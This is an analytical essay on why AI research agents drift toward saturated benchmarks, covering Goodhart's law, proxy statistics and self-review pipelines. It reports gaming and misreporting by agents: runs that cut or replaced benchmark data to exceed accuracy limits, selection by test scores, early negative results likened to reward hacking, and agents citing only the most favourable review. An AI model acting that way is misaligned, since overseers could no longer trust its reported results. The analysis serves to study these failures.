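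The choice of data made this worse. The personality agent trained on small sets of examples and used traits that appeared hand-picked. The agent designing the alarm used real tables from OpenML, a public repository, but created most of the changes in the data artificially. It used data with natural changes only in its last experiments, to support a conclusion it had already reached. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated this task, found and used naturally changing data, but it spent most of its $3,000 model budget trying out hypotheses before testing a candidate at scale.

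This looks like a streetlight effect, because artificial data are quick to make and small tests are quick to run. It doesn't look like score seeking, because both agents began with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. Both also ran checks that an agent wanting an impressive result would have had good reason to skip. The personality agent compared its method with a rival under an equal training budget, and the comparison overturned its main claim. When a second model seemed to reverse the other agent's negative finding, that agent checked the statistics and found an error.

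Some of Kirgis's collaborators viewed the negative results less charitably. They argued that settling on a negative result too early resembles reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its instructions without doing what people wanted. A negative result can be an easy way to finish, and Du and Chung's prompts for Meta Reflection list claiming impossibility from flawed arguments as a way for an agent to declare its work complete. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

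Kirgis and colleagues use the term reward hacking only for papers that mislead a reviewer into giving a high score, and they found no significant evidence of this. Their narrower definition is more useful here because the agents' reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, so if the agents were pursuing high review scores, they were doing it poorly. The evidence fits poor judgment about when a hypothesis is worth a better test.

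### First choices and self-set thresholds

The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped ideas one at a time, which makes it hard to compare the ideas they pursued with those they neglected. In RTASTE, Kanke had another system run all five of an agent's proposed experiments, including the ones the agent considered least worthwhile.

Kanke's instructions discouraged benchmark chasing. The agents were asked to do novel research and told that well-supported negative findings could be valuable and that they didn't need to improve the metric in the paper they had read. AI reviewers classified 66% of the completed experiments as building on that paper, 24% as checking one of its claims, and only 5% as opening a new direction.

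Many of the ideas were obvious. To measure this, Kanke asked each of the six models to list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44% of the agents' proposals matched an item on these lists. For one paper about faster text generation, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, all began by checking whether the paper's argument was correct. An obvious check can still be worth running. AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper.

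The agents were worse at judging which of their experiments mattered most. The experiment an agent ranked first was also the AI auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well, trailing by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval for the difference: −8 to 15). The agents' rankings may add something, but Kanke's data don't show that they do.

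One reason is that the agents tended to rank their experiments in the order they wrote them, putting the first one on top 47% of the time. They also tended to write obvious experiments early. Of the experiments written first, 61% matched the lists of obvious ideas, compared with 35% of those written last.

The preferred experiments were also more likely to meet the success thresholds that the agents had set themselves. First choices passed 47% of the time and last choices 29%. This could mean that agents prefer safe successes, although concern for their own success can't explain the rankings Kanke collected from models that hadn't proposed the experiments. Those models also favoured the experiments written first and the obvious ones. Shuffling the experiments before ranking could test the effect of position.

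An agent's choice of threshold can determine whether even a well-chosen experiment passes. Suppose an experiment finds a difference of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 9. It passes if the agent required the best estimate to exceed 5, but fails if the lower end of the interval had to exceed 5. Among experiments that the auditors judged sound, 96 of 213 with a plain threshold passed, compared with 28 of 125 that used one end of a confidence interval. Bolder ideas probably account for some of the gap.

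The reviewers found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that passed. They found it informative in half of those that failed, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. An agent that kept only its passing experiments would therefore keep some inconclusive results and discard many useful ones.

AI models made all these judgments of value, and two of the three auditors were also among the six models being tested. The auditors saw the outcomes before judging value, which may have led them to favour experiments with clear positive results. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully. An agent might choose more carefully if its first choice used up its whole budget.

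### Datasets in finished papers

The datasets in agent-written papers are another record of what agents choose, but the three main papers from the shadow evaluations are too few to establish how often agents choose old benchmarks.

To establish this, a count would have to record how each dataset was used, because CIFAR-10 in an agent's paper could be the evaluation target or a quick check that the code works. It would also have to record the best published score when the agent made its choice, because a benchmark that is saturated now may have had plenty of room for improvement then. Human papers on the same questions would provide a baseline, since human researchers reuse familiar datasets too.

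Published papers are a biased sample. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all and report only the acceptances. If reviewers prefer standard benchmarks, those benchmarks will be more common in the accepted papers than in all the papers the agents wrote.

Kanke's released data offer a way around this problem. Each of the 415 proposals names the data, code or models it would use, and the agents wrote them all before seeing any results. Someone could count how many proposals rely on saturated benchmarks, including those an agent ranked last. The count would have to account for the datasets in the original papers, because an agent that reuses one of them may only be following the human authors.

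## How a measurable gain comes to stand in for scientific significance

Counting the datasets in agents' papers would show which ones the agents chose but not why. One explanation is that they optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. In research, people want scientific significance, which is how much a result would change what informed researchers believe or do. An agent can observe a score during a run but not scientific significance.

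The explanation amounts to a short argument:

- Agents favour projects whose success they can show.
- Nobody measures a project's significance during the run.
- On a saturated benchmark, the size of a gain has little to do with its significance.
- So an agent that selects harder for gains on saturated benchmarks gets little extra significance.

The argument doesn't depend on an agent wanting high scores or deceiving anyone. It is also consistent with productive work on a fixed metric when the score and the goal are nearly the same, as in AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics.

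### Evidence for the premises

The claim that agents favour demonstrable success has direct but mixed support. Du and Chung saw their agents drift towards memory performance, which had a clear metric. When Luo and colleagues showed published scores to AI Scientist-v2, it preferred datasets with high accuracy to those with room for a large gain. The argument still holds, because high accuracy on an easy dataset is an even worse guide to significance than a gain is.

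Almost by definition, nobody measures significance during the run, because other researchers react only after they have read the result. Some fields also lack a good substitute measure. Du and Chung give the example of a circuit inside a language model, where a complete list of weights and computations is accurate but researchers value it much less than an insightful explanation of what the circuit does. An agent can still estimate significance, and the argument is weaker if its estimates are good.

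There is no direct evidence that gain and significance are only weakly related, so the case for this premise currently rests on arithmetic and individual examples. Luo and colleagues invented a task and recorded which datasets the agents chose for it, but they did not record whether gains on those datasets would have mattered to anyone. To measure the relation, someone would have to collect many projects on saturated benchmarks and ask experts to rate their significance without seeing the scores.

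### How much significance selection buys

Suppose an agent compares n projects and picks the one with the largest gain. Let U be a project's gain and V its significance. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average project and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If U and V follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, then

V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is the part of significance that is unrelated to the gain. Picking the largest gain doesn't favour any particular value of Z, so Z still averages zero. The expected significance of the chosen project is therefore

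E[V] = ρ × (expected maximum of n standard normal variables)

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal variables. The bell curve is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half of that, or 2.51. If the correlation between score and significance is 0.7, the best-scoring of 100 projects has an expected significance of 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.1, the expected significance is 0.1 × 2.51 = 0.25 standard deviations above average.

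| Projects compared | Expected largest gain | Expected significance, ρ = 0.7 | Expected significance, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 4.51 | 0.64 |

The last row uses a value from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Expected significance is lower for an agent that compares ten billion projects with a correlation of 0.1 than for one that compares four projects with a correlation of 0.7, where it is 0.72.

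The average also doesn't show how often choosing the best-scoring project goes wrong. If the correlation between score and significance is 0.1, the best-scoring of 100 projects is less significant than the average project about 40% of the time, compared with about 1% if the correlation is 0.7.

Both correlations are invented, but saturation can plausibly turn one into the other. If true gains vary between projects with standard deviation s and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, then

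measured correlation = true correlation × √(s² / (s² + e²))

The difference between two single training runs in the earlier image example had a standard deviation of 0.14 points. On a new benchmark, where true gains might vary by a full point, this noise only lowers a true correlation of 0.7 between gains and significance to a measured 0.69. On a saturated benchmark, where true gains might vary by only 0.05 points, the measured correlation falls to 0.24. More training runs would recover some of the loss. But true gains on a saturated benchmark may also be less closely related to significance, perhaps because they come from careful tuning that produced no new knowledge. If their true correlation with significance is 0.3, the measured correlation is 0.10.

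According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation between score and significance would have to be about 0.91 for the best-scoring of 100 projects to have an even chance of also being the most significant. So even with a good benchmark, the winner will usually not be the most significant project. Scores are still useful, because the winner's expected significance rises with the number of projects compared.

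A better response is to look for a proxy that tracks significance more closely. Suppose an agent ranked the same 100 projects by a rough estimate of their significance, and the estimate had a correlation of 0.3 with their true significance. The top-ranked project's expected significance would be 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, three times as far above it as if the agent had ranked the projects by measurable gain, with a correlation of 0.1.

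In Kanke's experiment, the agents' first choices matched the AI auditors' favourites 38% of the time, which gives some indication of how good such estimates are. In the same simulations, a correlation of 0.25 produces a match about 30% of the time and a correlation of 0.66 produces one half the time, so the correlation for the agents' estimates would be somewhere between the two. This is encouraging, but the earlier doubts about those rankings apply here too.

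### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes the general problem with proxies. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The later, popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

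*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relation to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. The correlation formula describes this case. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable because no measure is exact. It is also the mildest case. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out that if this is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which here means treating a record gain as probably smaller than it looks.

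*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that regressional error deserves to be called Goodhart's law, since the name suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong and ordinary selection error is expected. Regressional error alone can make a search for higher scores unproductive, but it can't make the chosen project worse than a random one on average, as long as scores correlate positively with scientific significance. The harm in benchmark chasing comes from the better work the agent could have done instead.

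In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy and the goal may be related differently at extreme values than in the range where people first observed them. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. This variant fits saturated benchmarks especially well, because scores above the ceiling set by wrong labels no longer reflect better image recognition.

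Good ideas can raise a score, but an agent can also raise it in other ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies language models trained to maximise a score from a second model that rates their answers. It describes a case in which the second model gives long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Training to maximise those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

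When an agent tests a new training method and then switches to a larger model, its score rises because of the larger model, not the new method. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that choosing among finished algorithms by their test scores can't cause this problem, because the choice doesn't change how well they work. The problem can arise when the agent modifies a method to raise its score.

In the adversarial case, a second party with different goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. A research agent would fit this case if its developers rewarded high scores and it pursued the reward at the expense of the research. Its choice of an easy dataset is weak evidence of that, since bad judgment can lead to the same choice.

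Regressional error is always present, and the extremal and causal forms explain much of what is specific to saturated benchmarks. An adversarial explanation requires evidence about the agent's aims, which nobody has yet provided for benchmark choice.

### When stronger selection backfires

The correlation formula assumes a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi study what happens when such errors are more common. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error and raise the threshold the proxy must pass. If the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising with the threshold. They call this outcome benign, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the cases that pass falls towards zero.

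The outcome can be much worse when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. A very high proxy value is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a good project. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and b describes the tail of the error. If b is 3, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the expected goal to a hundredth. The example is extreme because it assumes that large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found a similar contrast in a simpler model. Normally distributed errors had only a very weak effect, but the correlation among the top scores was negative when the error had a thicker power-law tail than the goal.

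Luo and colleagues' test with deliberately wrong labels illustrates heavy-tailed errors in practice. Sixteen of AI Scientist-v2's 20 runs ended within 3 percentage points of the accuracy limit set by the wrong labels, while the other four, which had replaced or cut down the benchmark data, ended 20 to 30 points above it. Anyone who chose the run with the highest accuracy would have chosen an invalid one.

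More attempts would make this worse. If a fifth of runs produce such a score, as happened here, a search of three runs includes at least one about half the time, and a search of 20 almost always does. Checking that the agent used the full test set would remove this error, so heavy tails depend partly on how carefully someone inspects the winning run.

### A worn benchmark or an open question

An agent usually has to choose a project before it knows what gain the project will produce. Suppose it can choose between two projects. The first uses a saturated benchmark and has an 80% chance of producing a measurable gain with a scientific significance of 0.02. The second addresses an open question and has a 15% chance of producing a result with a scientific significance of 1.

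An agent that maximises its chance of success picks the benchmark. Expected significance favours the open question by a factor of more than nine:

- worn benchmark: 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016
- open question: 0.15 × 1 = 0.15

The numbers are invented, but the ranking holds unless the open question's chance of success falls below 1.6%, its result is worth less than about 0.11, or the benchmark gain is worth more than about 0.19.

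A difference in time can reverse the comparison more easily. If the agent could finish ten benchmark projects in the time one open question takes, they would be worth 0.16 in total, slightly more than the open question's 0.15. But this requires ten separate gains worth having, and a saturated benchmark may not have room for more than one.

The greatest uncertainty is whether agents have a 15% chance of answering a worthwhile open question. If the true figure is 1%, the saturated benchmark is the better choice. Kirgis and colleagues' rejected papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are a reason not to assume a high one. An agent that overestimates its ability could waste a large budget by following the expected-value rule.

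Researchers can also learn from a failed attempt. If a failure on the open question is worth 0.1 on average, because other researchers learn which approach not to try, the expected value of the project rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235. Researchers learn almost nothing from a failure on the saturated benchmark, because they already expected that the method would not add a tenth of a point.

How much an agent learns from a failed experiment depends on how reliably the experiment detects a correct idea. Suppose the agent's idea has a 30% chance of being right, and its experiment detects a correct idea half the time and never gives a false positive. The experiment then has a 15% chance of success, and a failure lowers the probability that the idea is right only from 30% to 18%. If the experiment detected a correct idea 90% of the time, the chance of success would be 27%, and a failure would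 lower the probability to 4%. The agent would gain more from improving the experiment in this way than from moving to an easier question.

Failures can also do damage, because an agent that writes up a weak test as proof that an approach is impossible may discourage people from pursuing a good idea. If each failure had a value of about −0.16, the open question would have no advantage over the benchmark.

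The choice also looks different for one agent than for a group. A single run on the open question fails 85% of the time. But if ten agents each attempt a different question of this kind independently, at least one succeeds about 80% of the time, which is as likely as a gain on the saturated benchmark. A laboratory that grades each run separately may therefore favour agents that make choices the laboratory wouldn't want.

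### Habits and abandoned claims

One objection is that some of this behaviour isn't optimisation. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four benchmarks on a shuffled list, which can be explained without a theory of proxies.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that poor methods can spread among human scientists without anyone choosing them for selfish reasons. It is enough that research habits vary, that some habits lead to more publications, and that students and colleagues copy the habits of successful researchers. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, a follow-up on possible reforms, similarly assumes only that hiring and promotion are competitive and that exploitable metrics affect who succeeds.

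AI development has similar bottlenecks. Developers try different prompts and search procedures, keep the ones that perform well, and share them. An agent could therefore have a score-seeking habit because its developers selected for high scores, even if the agent never reasons about scores. It might also have learned human habits from published papers, which had to get past reviewers before they became training data.

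This reply shows that habit and optimisation are compatible, but Agent Laboratory's benchmark choices still shouldn't count as support for the argument. Taking the first items on a shuffled list brings no advantage in score, and there is no evidence that developers kept the system because it chose this way. Luo and colleagues did find that it favoured finished studies with good test scores, so it can still select for scores later in a run.

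Agents that abandon positive claims are a more serious problem for the argument. Both main agents in the shadow evaluations gave up marketable claims and reported negative results. It is better to accept these runs as counterexamples than to count a negative paper as a "demonstrable success" on the grounds that the task was to produce a paper. If the term covers both reaching a high score and giving one up, the premise no longer predicts anything.

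The shadow evaluations had no leaderboard, while AI Scientist-v2 had access to published scores when it chose the easy datasets. Agents may therefore pursue a score mainly when one is available. However, the two experiments used different models, instructions and tasks, so the difference could have other causes.

### Human researchers under similar incentives

Human researchers face similar incentives, so the behaviour may have nothing to do with AI. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of newly hired evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. New hires had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. If hiring depends on publications, researchers who publish quickly have an advantage over those who spend longer on each study.

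Smaldino and McElreath use statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect that really exists, as evidence that good advice isn't enough to counter this. They collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would have missed such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no sign of rising over those decades, although the first widely cited warning appeared in 1962.

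They also simulated competing laboratories. The simulated researchers never cheated, but laboratories that published more had more successors who copied their methods. Selection for output made the methods worse and raised the share of false discoveries. Replication studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it. A simulation can only show that the mechanism is possible, and the persistence of low statistical power could have other explanations, such as the cost of large studies.

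The human problem differs somewhat from benchmark chasing. *Reproducibility of science* quotes a model in which researchers who want to maximise career success should pursue novel results with small studies that have only 10–40% power. About half of their published conclusions would be wrong. A benchmark chaser does nearly the opposite, because it takes a familiar task and may produce a real gain that nobody needed. The incentives are alike in that both reward a result that is easy to produce and recognise. (The small tests in the shadow evaluations look more like the human pattern, except that they led to doubtful negative results.)

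The comparison is a good reason not to treat benchmark chasing as a defect peculiar to AI, but the behaviour can still do harm. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as optimisation becomes more powerful, and agents can try many more projects than people can. Moving from 10 projects to 100 raises the expected largest gain from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations. If gain and significance have a correlation of 0.1, the expected significance of the project with the largest gain rises by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A research literature that ranks papers by their gains could therefore accumulate impressive scores much faster than knowledge.

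No one knows whether agents chase benchmarks more than people do. Researchers could find out by giving human machine-learning scientists the same shuffled list of 20 datasets and published scores.

### Benchmarks that once tracked something

Benchmarks became popular because their scores can reflect real progress. Across methods ranging from word counts to large neural networks, a higher score on film reviews probably reflects better language understanding. This link can hold even after years of competition, as the new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet showed.

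Benchmark gains can correlate with scientific significance overall and still be a poor guide to choosing among the best methods. In the bell-curve model with an overall correlation of 0.7, the correlation within the top 1% of projects by gain is only about 0.29. These projects have similar gains, so most of the differences in their significance come from other factors.

Even with this narrowing, an extra tenth of a point in the model adds the same expected significance near the ceiling as anywhere else, though fewer tenths are left to gain. Someone who thinks gains near the ceiling are worth less per point has to show that the relation between score and significance has itself changed, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime.

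When Northcutt and colleagues corrected mislabelled pictures in ImageNet, the corrections overturned the ranking of models on those pictures but barely changed it on the full test set. A benchmark can therefore be a reasonable measure overall even if some of its items are unreliable. Those items matter most once the best methods have solved nearly all the others.

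## How an agent's self-review rewards higher scores

An agent may favour projects whose success it can show, because its own pipeline rewards them. Self-review can reward these projects during a run, when a model picks which experiment to develop further, and again when a model judges the finished draft.

Outside checks on these judgments are rare. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run the whole research loop on their own. Only one, which predates language-model agents, had an externally validated check inside the loop.

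### Choosing among experiments

Agent Laboratory scores one run at a time. Its mle-solver module writes and runs a machine-learning program. A scoring model then receives the research plan, the code, the intermediate outputs and the final results, which often include results on the test set, and gives the run a score between 0 and 1. The module edits or rewrites the highest-scoring program and runs it again. *Agent Laboratory* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, describes the score as an assessment of how effective the code is.

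AI Scientist-v2 grows a tree of experiments, each with a plan, a program and results. A model compares all the working candidates and picks the best, rather than scoring each one separately. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) lists performance metrics, training dynamics and plot quality among the selection criteria. Here too, the model has access to test results. The experiments run in four stages, and the winner of each stage becomes the starting point for the next, so a bad choice early on affects everything that follows.

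Neither description mentions scientific significance as a criterion. Both models receive the plan, so they could assess whether a result answers the research question, but comparing numbers is much easier.

Newer systems still show the model scores. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), one model picks both the experiment to extend and the hypothesis to test next. It receives a list of earlier experiments with their hypotheses and scores, and can retrieve the code, training curves and output of any of them. If it retrieves these, it can use them to investigate a suspiciously good score.

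### Five candidates with reversed test scores

Luo and colleagues tested how much the test score influences these choices. For each system, they collected 20 research projects on their coloured-shapes task and took five candidate experiments from each. They chose candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, so that one was clearly the best and another clearly the worst.

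They then copied each set and reversed only the test scores, so the best candidate received the worst one's score, the second-best received the fourth's, and the middle one kept its own. A model that ignored test scores would choose the same way from both versions. Each system's selection model chose ten times from each version of each project, giving 200 choices per condition.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
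|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced both systems, but they influenced AI Scientist-v2 more. Agent Laboratory still picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores more often than any other. AI Scientist-v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores about half the time, which it never did with the original scores.

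When the test scores were reversed, AI Scientist-v2 chose the first or fifth candidate 80.5% of the time, so it seems to have followed one set of scores or the other rather than weighing them together. But differences between projects could produce the same pattern, for example if the test scores were much further apart in some than in others.

Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for Agent Laboratory and below 10⁻³⁰ for AI Scientist-v2. These are too small because they were calculated as if the 200 choices were independent, when they came from only 20 projects. In the worst case, a system would make the same choice all ten times for each project, leaving 20 independent choices per condition. Fisher's exact test on the fall in first-ranked choices would then give a p-value of about 0.05 for Agent Laboratory and 0.004 for AI Scientist-v2. The effect is therefore well supported for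 AI Scientist-v2 and somewhat less certain for Agent Laboratory.

Suspicion of a bug can't explain why AI Scientist-v2 chose the fifth candidate so often. The validation and test sets had thousands of rows of the same kind, so a candidate with a high validation score and a low test score probably has a bug, and a careful researcher might reject it for that reason. But the fifth candidate's scores conflicted just as badly, with a low validation score and a high test score.

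The system's instructions may be part of the explanation. codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a blog post about the system's code, reports that the selection prompt includes a warning not to trust validation loss too much. A model that follows this advice could easily rely on the test score instead. This is a guess, and repeating the experiment without the warning would test it.

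Choosing by test score also inflates the reported result, as it did for the best of twenty equal methods. The inflation matters more on benchmarks with less headroom.

All five candidates in a set used the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that self-review prefers saturated benchmarks. Hiding the test scores would stop this misuse of the test set, but the models would presumably then choose by validation score, which is no better a guide to significance.

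A preference for high scores could lead to benchmark chasing if the candidate experiments used different datasets. Suppose one experiment scores 97% on an easy dataset where the state of the art is 98%, and another scores 64% on a hard dataset where the state of the art is 58%. A model that compares raw accuracy will choose the first, even though only the second beats the state of the art. This preference could help explain AI Scientist-v2's perfect scores on substitute data, though nobody has tested this directly.

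### Self-review in the shadow evaluations

The reviewer in the shadow evaluations saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, so it judged the paper rather than the choice between experiments. Kirgis and colleagues also told their agents to consult three outside AI tools that review papers.

This self-review didn't reward the agents for good-looking results. The first review of the personality paper gave it 3 out of 10, and the agent responded by running the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. In the run on the alarm for changing data, ten rounds of review and revision each ended in a "Weak Reject". When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated that task, its reviewer also kept rejecting the drafts.

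Some of the agent's objections were very close to the human experts'. One expert complained that the personality traits "appear hand-picked", and the agent had called them "the friendliest possible case" in its final self-review. In its self-review of the other paper, the agent objected, as Nguyen did, that a few failed attempts don't show that no better alarm exists.

But the reviews listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats that made the claims more accurate but did not strengthen the evidence.

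The reviewer's verdicts were also too lenient. It mostly gave a "Weak Reject" where the experts gave a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject". An agent could reasonably take a weak rejection to mean that the paper needed small repairs, which is what both agents made. Kirgis and colleagues think better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change their approach.

The agents' bias towards approval was clearest when reviews disagreed. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other reviews were far less favourable, and one included the warning that "the results hinge on n=1 cells", meaning some results came from a single run. Both agents gave too much weight to the favourable review and cited it in their final reports.

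More reviewers can make this problem worse if the agent can rely on whichever review it likes best. Suppose each of four reviewers would accept a bad paper 20% of the time, independently of the others. The paper then has a 59% chance of being accepted by at least one reviewer, compared with a 0.16% chance of being accepted by all four.

The self-reviewer's constant rejections don't prove that it could recognise good research. Both papers were poor, so a model that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. Finding out whether the self-reviewer can recognise good research requires testing it on good papers as well as bad ones.

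### Approval of flawed proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on both sound and unsound research proposals. Ho and colleagues took 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference and used a model to reduce each one to a proposal with a hypothesis and an experimental plan but no results. They counted 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound, based on the conference reviewers' soundness ratings of the original papers, and left out papers with middling ratings. Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

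With ordinary instructions, the models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. If half of all proposals were sound, an approved proposal would have about a 55% chance of being sound, compared with 50% for one picked at random.

Ho and colleagues also told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, and approval of sound ones fell to 36.2%. If half the proposals were sound, as before, the chance that an approved proposal was sound would rise to about 65%, but the agent would reject almost two-thirds of the sound ones.

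The averages hide large differences between models. Llama 3.3 70B approved 98% of the unsound proposals under ordinary instructions, while GPT-5.4 approved 35%. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, sound or unsound. Claude Opus 4.6 was better balanced under the strict instructions than under the ordinary ones. The constant rejections in the shadow evaluations could therefore reflect the instructions or the model as much as the quality of the papers.

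The soundness ratings are imperfect because the conference reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

The models detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments badly mismatched the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was less sensitive to subtler flaws.

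This bias towards approval can't come from a preference for high scores, since the proposals contained no results. It could still lead a reviewer to approve proposals that chase benchmarks. Even a reviewer that judged soundness perfectly wouldn't prevent this, because a sound experiment can still produce a gain that nobody needed.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that AI reviewers may lack the knowledge to recognise flawed work because they learned from a literature that mostly reports successes. It proposes testing this by giving reviewers examples of failed research and checking whether they detect more errors. Until someone runs that experiment, the explanation is only plausible.

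### What AI reviewers value in finished papers

Studies of how well AI reviewers judge finished papers have had mixed results. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), ten machine-learning experts reviewed research written by agents, and the AI judge agreed with a human reviewer nearly as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other. Human reviewers often disagree, so this is a modest standard, but the result suggests that AI reviews aren't arbitrary.

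*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared human reviews of 1,441 conference papers with reviews by GPT-5-mini. The model was close to the human reviewers on strong papers and too generous to weak ones. It put more emphasis on empirical rigour and implementation than the humans did, and less on novelty and clarity. A thorough study with a small gain on a familiar benchmark might therefore do better with an AI reviewer than with a human one, though the comparison didn't test such papers separately.

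A model that reviews an agent's paper may also prefer machine-written text. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined 15 pairs of papers on the same subject where AI reviewers had scored the machine-written paper much higher than the human-written one. People judged the human-written paper better in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one better in 33.3%. These pairs had the largest differences in score, so they show that the bias can be serious but not how common it is.

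*MLRC-Bench* (2025) found that AI judges' ratings of how innovative a solution was did not match how well it performed. Judges could still be biased toward high scores, because the same judge can overrate a dull method when it sees an impressive number and a cleverly described one when it doesn't.

### Invented papers with large gains

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) came closest to varying the size of the reported gain. They had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, using several strategies to make the papers convincing. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues set two pass marks using reviews of 200 real conference submissions. The stricter was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%.

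| Strategy | Accepted, stricter mark | Accepted, looser mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Add polished statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Polish the writing and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| Choose favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% |

Papers with extraordinary gains had the highest acceptance rate by a wide margin. They also drew more suspicion than papers using any other single strategy, with at least one reviewer raising an integrity concern in 39.5% of them. But a third of the o3 reviews that included such a concern about these papers still gave an accepting score.

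Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't solve this. In a mixed set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share that received at least one warning rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have gone to real papers. Still, the reviewers' written concerns had little effect on their scores. Similarly, the agents in the shadow evaluations received serious objections but kept their basic approach.

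The high acceptance rate for large gains is suggestive, but it has no baseline because every paper used some strategy. Polished writing may be the closest to a neutral condition, since honest authors polish their writing too, and the acceptance rate for extraordinary gains was 23 points higher than for polished writing at both pass marks. But the extraordinary-gains strategy also told the writer to describe the gain as an advance for the whole field, so a reviewer might have responded to the language more than to the number.

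Jiang and colleagues also didn't vary how much room for improvement the benchmarks had. An extraordinary gain is nearly impossible on a saturated benchmark, so a reviewer that rewards only large gains would push an agent towards harder benchmarks. Benchmark chasing depends on whether reviewers also reward small gains that mean little.

### Isolating a reward for small gains

None of these studies isolates a reward for gains on saturated benchmarks, and nobody seems to have published one that does. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of bias in AI peer review, used a design that would isolate it. It had models evaluate the same manuscript repeatedly and changed only the author details, so any difference in the reviews had to come from those details or from chance.

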